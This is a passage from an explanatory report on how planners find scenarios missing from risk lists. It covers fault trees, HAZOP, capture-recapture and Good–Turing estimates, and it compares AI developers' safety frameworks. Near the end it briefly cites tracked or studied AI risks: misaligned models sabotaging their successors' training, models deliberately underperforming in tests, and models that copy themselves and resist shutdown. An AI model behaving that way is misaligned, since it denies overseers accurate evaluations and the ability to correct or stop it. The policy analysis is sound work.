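| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues conclude that people overlooked what the tree left out, and that mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as students. The second conclusion looks too harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate, though they still did not adjust fully.

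A second study by the original team found the same effect. People who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall, which is worrying for anyone who uses such diagrams to estimate a reactor's total risk.

Later researchers have mostly argued about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The listed causes may come to mind more easily. People may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a battery drained by the headlights, for example, under whichever heading they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

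Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, think that none of these explanations fully accounts for the effect. They suggest that people start by giving every visible category an equal share and then adjust too little. Each branch starts at about 14% in a tree with seven branches and 25% in a tree with four, so removing some branches raises the estimates for the rest. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. If they are right, an assessor's estimate depends partly on how someone else divided the possibilities into categories, and splitting "everything else" into several headings would increase its total share whether or not the increase was justified.

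The "should be" column also has a weakness. It comes from the students and mechanics who saw the full tree, not from a record of real breakdowns, and seeing "mischief" in print may have led them to exaggerate it. The experiment shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but not which is closer to the truth.

### Whether the largest case covers the smaller ones

Planners who give up on listing every scenario sometimes prepare for the largest one and assume that this covers the rest. The assumption holds when scenarios differ in only one respect and preparation for a larger one is always enough for a smaller one. For example, a wall that holds back a seven-metre flood will also hold back a five-metre one. The calculation for the earthquake fires met these conditions because only the number of meltdowns mattered.

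It fails as soon as a second dimension matters. Suppose a city prepares to shelter 10,000 people for one night and stocks 10,000 beds and 10,000 daily rations. A smaller disaster then makes 2,000 people homeless for 30 days. They have five beds each, but the food runs out after

10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 days,

and they need 60,000 rations in all. Neither case is simply the larger one. Kaplan and Garrick make the same point about damage, which may consist of both deaths and lost property, or of how many people receive radiation and how large a dose each gets. Ten thousand people with a trivial dose need reassurance and screening, while ten with a severe dose need intensive hospital care.

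The city can prepare for both disasters by working out what each demands and storing the larger amount of each item, here 10,000 beds and 60,000 rations. This is better than combining the worst of each dimension and planning for 10,000 people over 30 days, which would take 300,000 rations, five times as many as either disaster requires. Both methods depend on knowing which dimensions matter. If many of the homeless are babies and the planners didn't consider age, neither store will contain infant formula.

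A response that suits a large disaster is sometimes wrong for a small one. Evacuation may save a town from a long leak of poisonous gas, but in a brief leak people may be safer indoors with the windows shut.

### Enough for a decision

Lewis and colleagues were surely right that nobody can prove a list of scenarios complete. But a regulator deciding whether to license a reactor only needs to know whether the missing scenarios could change the decision.

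An incomplete list of scenarios can be enough to show that a nuclear plant is too dangerous, because a missing scenario can add to the total risk but cannot reduce it. If the limit were 10 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years and the listed accidents already came to 12, the regulator could refuse the licence without worrying about omissions.

Showing that it is safe enough is much harder. In the earlier example the listed accidents came to at most 5, so the unlisted ones must add less than 5 more. A clean record would make a higher rate implausible, at the usual 5% level, only after

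3 ÷ (5/100,000) = 60,000 reactor-years,

and all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted for a similar reason that analysts could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. His colleagues were more hopeful, but their evidence was mainly that three years had passed without a major new discovery.

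Engineers can do better by listing what a reactor needs instead of what might happen to it. Its fuel has to stay cool, which takes water and usually power. Plants can prepare for the loss of either one without knowing what would cause it, as European operators did in the tests after Fukushima. The list of needs is short enough to check, and it is convincing because engineers understand the physics of hot fuel very well. A similar list would be much less convincing for a system whose needs and failures they understood poorly.

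Kaplan and Garrick also told critics that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to choose one over another. They were right, but the unlisted risks need not be equally large, and people have had more time to discover the risks of a technology with a long record. Even then, risks can go unnoticed, as when people burned coal for generations before scientists recognised that acid rain was damaging lakes and forests.

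## Methods for finding missing scenarios

Planners can search methodically for gaps in a list of scenarios and sometimes estimate how many remain, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Most published tests of these methods come from chemical plants, hospitals and defence projects. Hospitals in particular have enough incidents to check a list against.

### Questioning every part of a system

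A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which engineers go through a plant piece by piece and ask how each piece could deviate from its designers' intentions. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, trace the method to the chemical company ICI in 1963. The IEC now publishes an international standard for it, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). According to the University of Idaho's *HAZOP*, the team selects a component, notes what it should do, and combines a parameter such as flow or temperature with a guide word such as "no" or "more" to define a deviation. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

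Imagine a pump that adds two litres of bleach an hour from a tank to a village's drinking water. For flow, the guide words give these results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No bleach reaches the water | Empty tank | Villagers drink untreated water |
| More | Too much bleach | Wrong pump setting | Water harms people who drink it |
| Less | Too little bleach | Partly blocked pipe | Some germs survive |
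| As well as | Bleach and something else | Dirt in the tank | Dirt jams a valve |
| Part of | Liquid with little chlorine in it | Old stock that has lost its strength | Germs survive although the pump runs normally |
| Reverse | Drinking water enters the tank | Pump stops while the water main is under pressure | Tank overflows |
| Other than | A different liquid | Worker pours acid into the tank | Chlorine gas poisons the worker |

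Most people would think of the empty tank without help, but they might miss the stale bleach or the acid. With four parameters, the seven guide words produce 28 questions about this one pipe, though a few, such as "reverse temperature", make no sense. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that teams that pick deviations by rote from a standard list will probably miss important ones.

A HAZOP team tries to list every mechanism, but only within the system on its diagram. The team might record "no flow" and still not realise that a flood could block the road for the truck that delivers the bleach.

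Danish researchers and a chemical company measured how much HAZOP missed at a small unit for distilling methanol, which is flammable and poisonous. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, applied several methods in turn. After the HAZOP, they went through the operating instructions and asked what would happen if an operator took each step too early, too late or on the wrong object. They then used a checklist drawn from about 2,000 accident reports, and finally a safety inspection. Their results cover about 200 significant hazards that someone could have identified from the diagrams:

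| Methods used so far | Share of these hazards found |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| With analysis of operating errors | 99% |
| With accident checklist | 99.5% |
| With safety inspection | 100% |

The last figure is 100% only because the team assumed it had found everything by then. When engineers started up the plant, they found about 20 more hazards that no diagram could have revealed, which lowered the desk methods' score to about 90%.

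HAZOP scored low partly because the team carried it out before anyone had written the operating instructions. The unit also worked in batches, so normal conditions changed from step to step. The analysis of operating errors took 45 person-hours of meetings, three times as many as the HAZOP. The checklist took three people about 20 minutes and revealed one hazard that everybody had overlooked.

One of the worst dangers at the unit was that a single electronic fault could have opened the valve at the bottom of the kettle and released boiling methanol. The team had noticed this during the design and changed some of the controls, but its note was ambiguous and it never finished the work. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing every safety solution again after adopting it.

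*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises experiments by Suokas in which analysts using HAZOP found 89% of the hazards the method was designed to look for, but only 71% of those in accident reports. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that STPA, a newer method that treats accidents as failures of control, has revealed faults in some systems that the traditional methods missed. Because the methods look for different things, there is a strong case for combining them. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, adds that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated, so that they can choose the next method accordingly.

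Analysts can also work backwards from a defined failure, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did with its fault trees.

### Combining features and using standard lists

In morphological analysis, planners choose the features in which scenarios can differ, list the possible values of each, and consider every combination. For a pandemic they might use four dimensions:

- route: air, touch, food and water, or insects
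- spread before symptoms: yes or no
- time from one case to the next: up to four days, or longer
- share of patients who die: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 2%, or above 2%

This gives

4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations.

Planners can make a grid of possible combinations of disease traits, such as how a disease spreads and what share of patients it kills, and cross out any that are biologically impossible. In a grid with 48 places, Britain's two scenarios before 2020 would have filled two. A disease that spreads through the air before symptoms appear, takes five days to pass from one person to the next and kills 1% of patients belongs in another. An assessor working through the grid would have had to explain why Britain did not need to prepare for that disease. However, these traits are much easier to choose after COVID-19 than they would have been in 2010.

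A grid of this kind covers mechanisms, and also levels of harm if one of its dimensions measures harm, but it omits anything outside its dimensions. For example, none of the four dimensions concerns a government that ignores its own health agency, so planners could fill in all 48 cells without considering that possibility.

Adding dimensions soon makes the grid unmanageable. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) that the number of combinations is the product of the number of values in each dimension. Ten dimensions with three values each give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Planners can use fewer scenarios by requiring only that every pair of values from different dimensions appears together in at least one scenario. For the pandemic grid, 12 well-chosen scenarios are enough. However, planners may still miss a danger that arises only when three particular values coincide.

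A standard checklist of external hazards is much quicker to use. Engineers start with every hazard that might strike any site, from earthquakes and aircraft crashes to jellyfish that clog water intakes, and remove items according to written screening rules. They might remove a hazard that cannot occur at the site, does no more damage than another on the list, or is rarer than a stated limit. French engineers screened causes of flooding in a similar way after Blayais. Written rules let a later reader see why a hazard is missing and restore it if the facts have changed.

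The checklist helps engineers cover all the mechanisms, but it includes only hazards that somebody has already thought of. Screening can also remove hazards that are each rare but together add up to a serious risk, like the separate flood situations in France's 2013 guide, so engineers need a limit for the total as well as for each hazard. Removing a hazard because it is less damaging is risky too, because it may require different capabilities, as other pandemics did in Britain. A safer rule would remove a hazard only if the preparations for another one would also work against it.

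### Comparing the lists of separate teams

When people draw up a list of scenarios together, an early suggestion can steer the whole discussion. Organisers can avoid this by having teams work separately. The differences between the teams' lists also give some idea of how many scenarios both have missed.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups that used different methods to find risks at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours answering structured "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail and scores each failure. It listed 72 risks. Less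 than half of each list matched the other. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating, and none of these had a full match on the other list.

The method for estimating what both teams missed comes from biology. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch have marks. For scenarios, one team's list serves as the marked animals.

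Suppose that team A lists 40 scenarios and team B lists 30, with 24 on both lists. Team B has found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding the scenarios that A missed, its 30 are 60% of the total, which is therefore

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different scenarios, so about four are missing. At the warfarin service, Potts and colleagues estimated that there were 190 risks in total. The groups had listed about 110 different ones between them, leaving about 80 that neither had found.

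The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Teams that think alike find the same obvious scenarios and miss the same obscure ones. Imagine 80 scenarios, of which 40 are obvious and 40 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one, so on average it lists 36 + 4 = 40. The expected overlap is

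40 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.1² ≈ 33,

and the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 33 ≈ 48. The teams have listed about 47 scenarios between them and appear to have missed only one, when in fact they have missed 33.

Something like this probably happened at the warfarin service. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which stopped at the boundary of the service. Earlier investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but both lists largely omitted these risks. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although staff took blood. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. The real total may therefore be well above 190.

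Caseley and colleagues made the same calculation for two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military vehicle. Halfway through the competition, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, which implies a total of about 68. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which implies about 47. Together they had listed 46, so only one hazard seemed to be missing. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That is plausible, but the final figures also closely resemble those of the two imaginary teams that missed 33 scenarios. Both contractors worked to the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects.

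The result also depends on how somebody matches the entries. One contractor listed "human error", while the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, but for two of the others, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Differences between the designs reasonably explained most of the disagreements.

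With a third or fourth list, statisticians can estimate how far the teams depend on one another, as the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains. But no formula will reveal a blind spot that every team shares. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, a study of software inspections, warns that capture-recapture estimates can be far too low or far too high. They tend to be too high when teams divide the work, since this reduces the overlap between their lists. If the teams have similar training and sources, it is sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum.

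Planners should choose teams that differ in background and sources of information. Seniority is a less reliable guide. In one of Suokas's experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

A red team's job is to think like an opponent, which gives it a motive to find mechanisms that the planners have overlooked. The benefit disappears if the red team has to accept the planners' assumptions or if the planners can veto its ideas, as exercise planners vetoed the NORAD officers' Pentagon scenario in 2001.

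### Estimating surprises from incident records

An organisation with many recorded incidents can estimate how often it will meet a new type. It can use the Good–Turing rule, which Irving Good published in 1953. He and Alan Turing had developed it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). The rule states that the chance that the next event is of a new type is approximately the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a hospital has recorded 200 incidents, and 14 of them are the only ones of their type, the chance is

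14 ÷ 200 = 7%.

To see why this works, suppose that one of the 200 incidents, picked at random, had happened last. It would have surprised the hospital only if none of the other 199 was of the same type, which is true of 14 of the 200.

The rule assumes that the next incident arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones. If the hospital replaces its paper prescriptions with software, the 7% figure no longer applies.

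The answer also depends on how finely the hospital sorts its incidents. "Wrong dose" may be a common type, while "wrong dose of insulin on a night shift" may have occurred only once. Pal and colleagues showed this with about 1,500 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then divided these into 78 states by sensor angle and movement intensity. The estimated share of situations with too little data rose, although the recordings were the same. Here too, types are worth separating only where they require different preparations.

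Small numbers make the estimate uncertain, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) points out. A hospital that expects 14 single incidents could easily record as few as 7 or as many as 21 by chance, which would change the estimate to 3.5% or 10.5%.

The rule measures how complete a list of mechanisms is, weighted by how often each occurs. It does not measure harm, so a new type might be a lost form or a fatal overdose. It also covers only the kinds of incident that could have entered the records. In software testing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program crash, *STADS* (2018) uses the rule to put an upper limit on the chance that an error remains undiscovered. The limit covers only errors within the testing program's search space. Similarly, a hospital's records leave out whatever its staff do not notice or report.

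### Checking a list against events

A hold-out test checks whether a list fixed at one date contains the events that happened later. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) compares a German hospital's list of 23 ways its radiotherapy could fail with staff reports collected over the following 15 months. Two British studies made a similar comparison with incidents already on record. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) covers radiotherapy for lung cancer, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) covers the use of two antibiotics.

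| | Incidents compared with the list | Incidents on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Kornek and colleagues | 133, reported after the list was written | 91 (68%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38, from two years of records | 25 (66%) |
| Shebl and colleagues | 22, from three years of records | 13 (59%) |

Only the German study is a true hold-out test. In the other two, team members could have known about the incidents when they wrote their lists, which should have made the test easier. Even so, the two teams Shebl and colleagues studied both left out missed doses, the failure that staff at their hospitals reported most often. The omissions Gilmore and Rowbottom found were milder. Nine of the 13 incidents were delays or problems with appointments, and another was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

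The German result is less impressive than 68% suggests. Of the 91 matching reports, 68 concerned a single failure, in which staff had left an organ that needed protection out of the treatment plan, or had labelled or outlined it wrongly. Without that failure, the list covered only

(91 − 68) ÷ (133 − 68) = 23 ÷ 65 ≈ 35%

of the reports. The reporting screen also displayed the listed failures as buttons, which may have steered staff towards them, much as the visible branches influenced people in the fault-tree experiment. From the 42 reports that did not match, the hospital derived 16 new failures. Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference in risk scores between these and the original 23, so the omissions were not trivial.

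Only six of the 133 German reports described adverse events. Another 31 described near misses, in which chance or a safeguard prevented harm, and the rest described inconveniences such as repeated scans. Because near misses are much more common than accidents, planners can test a list within months by studying them.

Near misses are a biased sample, however, because they overrepresent failures that existing safeguards catch. Analysts can learn more by asking what stopped each event from becoming a disaster and what would have happened otherwise. At Blayais, for example, one group of cooling pumps kept working after the flood disabled the other, so the obvious scenario to add was a flood that disables both.

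Planners cannot wait for enough rare disasters to happen in their own country. They can check an old national risk register against what has happened since, or compare their scenarios with disasters in other countries. In both cases, they need to write the rules for what counts as a match before comparing, for the same reasons as when judging exercises.

### Opponents who look for the gaps

Leaving floods off a risk register does not make them more likely, but a terrorist or thief may choose a method because the defenders left it off their list. Guards at nine of a building's ten entrances would meet 90% of intruders who chose an entrance at random, but none of those who knew which entrance was unguarded and used it.

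Opponents who adapt undermine most of the methods above. The Good–Turing rule assumes that conditions stay the same, but an opponent who studies past attacks changes them. Screening by probability fails because a method of attack becomes more likely once defenders decide to ignore it. A list that covers 95% of past attacks may offer little protection if the other 5% are easy to carry out. The problem extends beyond criminals to banks, which can exploit the gaps in a published stress test.

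Defenders can make their choices harder to predict. If they can afford only three guards for ten entrances and always post them at the same three, an informed intruder will avoid those entrances. If they choose three at random every night, the intruder has a 30% chance of meeting a guard at any entrance. They can also show a red team the full list of scenarios and ask it to succeed with an attack that is not on it. They can also look for requirements that many attacks share, such as a pilot in a suicide hijacking.

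### Preparing for scenarios that are not on the list

Some scenarios will still be missing after all this work, but planners can reduce the damage by grouping the scenarios they have by the capabilities they require. A city with 30 scenarios might find that 20 require shelter for people who have left their homes, 15 require emergency power and only one requires special equipment for chemical leaks. Shelter and power are then likely to be useful in emergencies that nobody listed. The aim of grouping is a complete list of capabilities, which the city can test by asking someone to invent unfamiliar emergencies and checking whether any of them requires something new.

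Grouping fails when planners describe capabilities too loosely. "Testing for infection" would have put the small outbreak in Exercise Alice in the same group as COVID-19. Planners therefore need to state how much of each capability is required, how quickly and for how long.

Planners can also keep a reserve of money, staff or equipment that they have not assigned to any scenario. Past surprises give a rough idea of its size. If a city has spent £40 million on emergencies in ten years, and £6 million of this went on types that were not on its list at the time, it could start by reserving

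6 ÷ 40 = 15%

of its emergency budget. One very large surprise could still exceed this amount. A reserve is also an easy target for budget cuts, because nobody can say what it is for. And money cannot quickly buy things that take years to build, such as laboratories and trained staff.

### When to stop adding scenarios

Planners have to decide when to stop adding scenarios, because writing and analysing them takes time and the list could always be longer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) studied whether software inspectors could use overlap estimates to decide when to stop looking for defects. However, an estimate of how many scenarios are missing is not quite what a planner needs, because many of them would not change the plan.

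A more useful rule is to stop after a fixed number of new scenarios in a row have required no change to the plan. A change might be a new capability, a larger stockpile or a higher design limit. People who have not seen the list should write the new scenarios, and planners should fix the number in advance. If one in ten of the scenarios that such people might write would require a change, the chance that 30 in a row require none is

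0.9^30 ≈ 4%.

If 30 scenarios in a row reveal no flaw in a plan, that is good evidence that fewer than one in ten scenarios would reveal one. It takes a run of about 300 to show that fewer than one in 100 would, which only an organisation with a great deal at stake could justify. If the 25th scenario reveals that a hospital has no way to feed its patients during a power cut, the planners fix the plan and start counting again from zero.

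This rule is a suggestion, not an established standard, and it has the same weakness as the overlap estimate. Writers who all think alike can produce 30 harmless scenarios while missing the same dangerous one. It is safer to also require supporting evidence, such as a hold-out test or a low Good–Turing estimate. A low Good–Turing estimate is not enough on its own, because *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* warns that the estimate's variability in small samples can make people stop too early.

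The rule does not suit deliberate attacks, because an opponent needs only one gap. For these, defenders should keep searching until the best attack that a well-informed red team can still find would do less harm than it would cost to prevent.

Planners should reopen the list when conditions change, or when an accident or near miss requires something the plan lacks. The German hospital did this routinely, adding each new failure to its list and to the screen staff used to report failures.

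## The risk scenarios that AI developers and regulators use

Most developers of advanced AI track between two and four kinds of catastrophe, compared with the 23 ways radiotherapy could go wrong on the German hospital's first list. They name these catastrophes in safety frameworks, which are published policies explaining what dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish such frameworks. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them, twelve companies had published one and six had not. The choice of dangers now matters beyond the companies because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

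### Domains, thresholds and scenarios

AI developers describe dangers at three levels of detail. A domain is only a subject, such as cyber attacks. A threshold is the capability a model would need for the danger to become serious. A scenario describes how the harm would come about. Most companies publish domains and thresholds, but few publish scenarios.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber attacks. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Neither threshold specifies who attacks whom. Meta's 2025 framework was more concrete. In one of its scenarios, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce, a model breaks into a company's fully updated network and steals its secrets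 or holds it to ransom, for much less than criminals charge for the same service.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the company sets thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need. One threshold can therefore cover many scenarios, much as a search for trainee pilots would have covered many plans for a suicide hijacking, but it may not cover a path that nobody foresaw.

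That limitation matters because Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model is below all the thresholds. The company reasons that such a model should lack the abilities that the severe scenarios require. If the list omits a severe scenario, the company could clear a dangerous model, just as supervisors passed Dexia after a test in which no government defaulted.

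### What the developers track

| | Domains | Thresholds or scenarios | Search for new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | Must state its criteria for choosing risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves AI | Two thresholds for each domain | Periodic reviews, with five more areas under study |
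| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment | Thresholds in each domain, based on scenarios | Promises to keep assessing other domains |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Scenarios for each catastrophic outcome | Promised to look for new risks after release |
| xAI, 2025 | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | No stated process |

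A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

The lists overlap most on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, although the other four developers track them. The company says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns and legal duties in separate documents.

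Even where two companies track the same danger, they may react at different points. Both Anthropic and OpenAI worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of new risks. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. It gives the example of a normal year in which better hardware and methods are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double speed, a year would bring

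9 × 9 = 81 times.

One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is whether developing a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Doubling the speed would cut that to ten weeks, so a company that needed seven weeks for each generation would pass a doubling threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. The comparison is rough, because the two measures are not identical and each company also has a test based on whether AI can do its researchers' work, but it suggests that "automated research" can mean rather different things on two lists.

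### The study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion and grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas. One researcher did the initial scoring for three areas and a second did it for the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

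The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four domains, and most did not explain why they chose these over others. Scores were lowest for finding new domains, with nine companies at 0% and the other three at no more than 10%. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, suggested that red teams might come across new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described how it would look for them.

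The median of 16% measures how closely companies' documents match a demanding ideal, not what share of the dangers they have identified. A company could score badly and still be tracking the domain from which a catastrophe later comes.

The scores themselves are also open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues marked only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for work it described elsewhere, such as the open-ended red-teaming in Anthropic's 2022 account. A company could also score well for defining a threshold that was far too high. The scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The criteria came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study. SaferAI, which carried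 out the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

These objections weaken the ranking more than they weaken the finding about new domains. Readers may disagree about whether a threshold deserves 25% or 50%, but it takes little judgement to see that a document describes no search. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

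A company could have promised such a search, since OpenAI had already done so in the 2023 trial version of its framework. OpenAI planned to "go deep" on the tracked categories while a separate workstream looked for "unknown unknowns", and it admitted that its categories were almost certainly not exhaustive. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored no longer included the workstream.

### Changes since the scoring

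Since the study, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, which now requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months and state its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. Stating the criteria addresses part of the complaint about unexplained omissions if they are specific enough for an outsider to apply, but a company can explain its choices without looking for risks it has not already considered.

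The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added lower thresholds for weapons and for automated research and misalignment, to catch significant risks before they become severe. The company also promises to keep assessing whether other domains could be dangerous, but it gives no schedule or method. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the update an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

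Revisions can also remove detail. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had merged two cyber thresholds into one in September 2025 and replaced specific descriptions of weapons risks with a general reference to "uplift in reference scenarios". People outside the company can't check a model against a reference scenario unless they know what the scenario is.

OpenAI was still using its 2025 thresholds in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cyber attacks and would need stronger safeguards. This supports the use of written thresholds, because OpenAI had described the danger more than a year before it had a model that posed it.

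METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all twelve companies have a policy for updating their frameworks, so any of the lists can grow. But without a search for missing risks, the lists will probably grow only after an incident or a complaint.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the duty that the companies' own frameworks mostly lack. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have three duties when identifying risks.

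- They must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
- They must look for other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which of these are "systemic", meaning large enough for the law to cover.
- They must write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. The code leaves the number of scenarios and their detail to the company, as long as these are appropriate.

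Combining named risks with an open search is sensible because the named risks prevent a company from dropping an awkward subject, and the open search can cover subjects the drafters missed. The weakness is that the company both carries out the search and judges the result.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the company's own framework, to meet the European code and a Californian law. It covers the four named risks and no others. Perhaps OpenAI looked for others and found none that qualified, but the document describes the company's "structured processes" for identifying risks too briefly for a reader to tell. It is only a public summary of what OpenAI prepares for the EU, so regulators may have seen more.

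OpenAI's two lists also set different thresholds for harm. In its own framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal list has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The legal list also includes manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list in 2025. Manipulation is the only one of the four risks without tiers of severity. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, since much depends on who spreads the messages and how. But it also leaves the company with no defined point at which it must act on this risk, even though the risk is on the legal list.

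California's law could even discourage companies from promising to look for unknown risks. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company that promises to look every quarter could therefore be fined for missing a quarter, and it can avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

### The argument over short lists

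Developers have good reasons to keep their lists short. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI abilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it sets a high bar so that the worst risks receive enough attention. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Tracking takes a lot of work because the company has to test every major release and prepare safeguards in advance. With a fixed number of staff, a longer list would leave fewer people to work on each risk.

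Critics object more to what the lists omit than to their length. Fortune (2025) reported that several had singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding "key risk areas". Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing its five criteria, but note that it does not explain which of them the excluded categories fail.

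The requirement that a risk be measurable is the hardest to defend. It makes sense for deciding what to test, because without a test a company cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold, but it is a poor reason to stop preparing for a risk. Cohere rejected nuclear risks and self-replicating AI partly because the research on them was immature. Similarly, when their experts could not estimate the chance of anything larger than a small SARS outbreak, British health officials planned for nothing larger.

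OpenAI's "research categories", five areas it studies but does not yet track, are a partial solution. They include nuclear threats, models that deliberately underperform in tests, and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. A company could add a third list of the domains it has considered and rejected, with a one-sentence explanation for each. This would take a few days and no new tests, so limited staff is a weak excuse for not having one. Outsiders could also check the list against later events.

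### Exercises on AI emergencies

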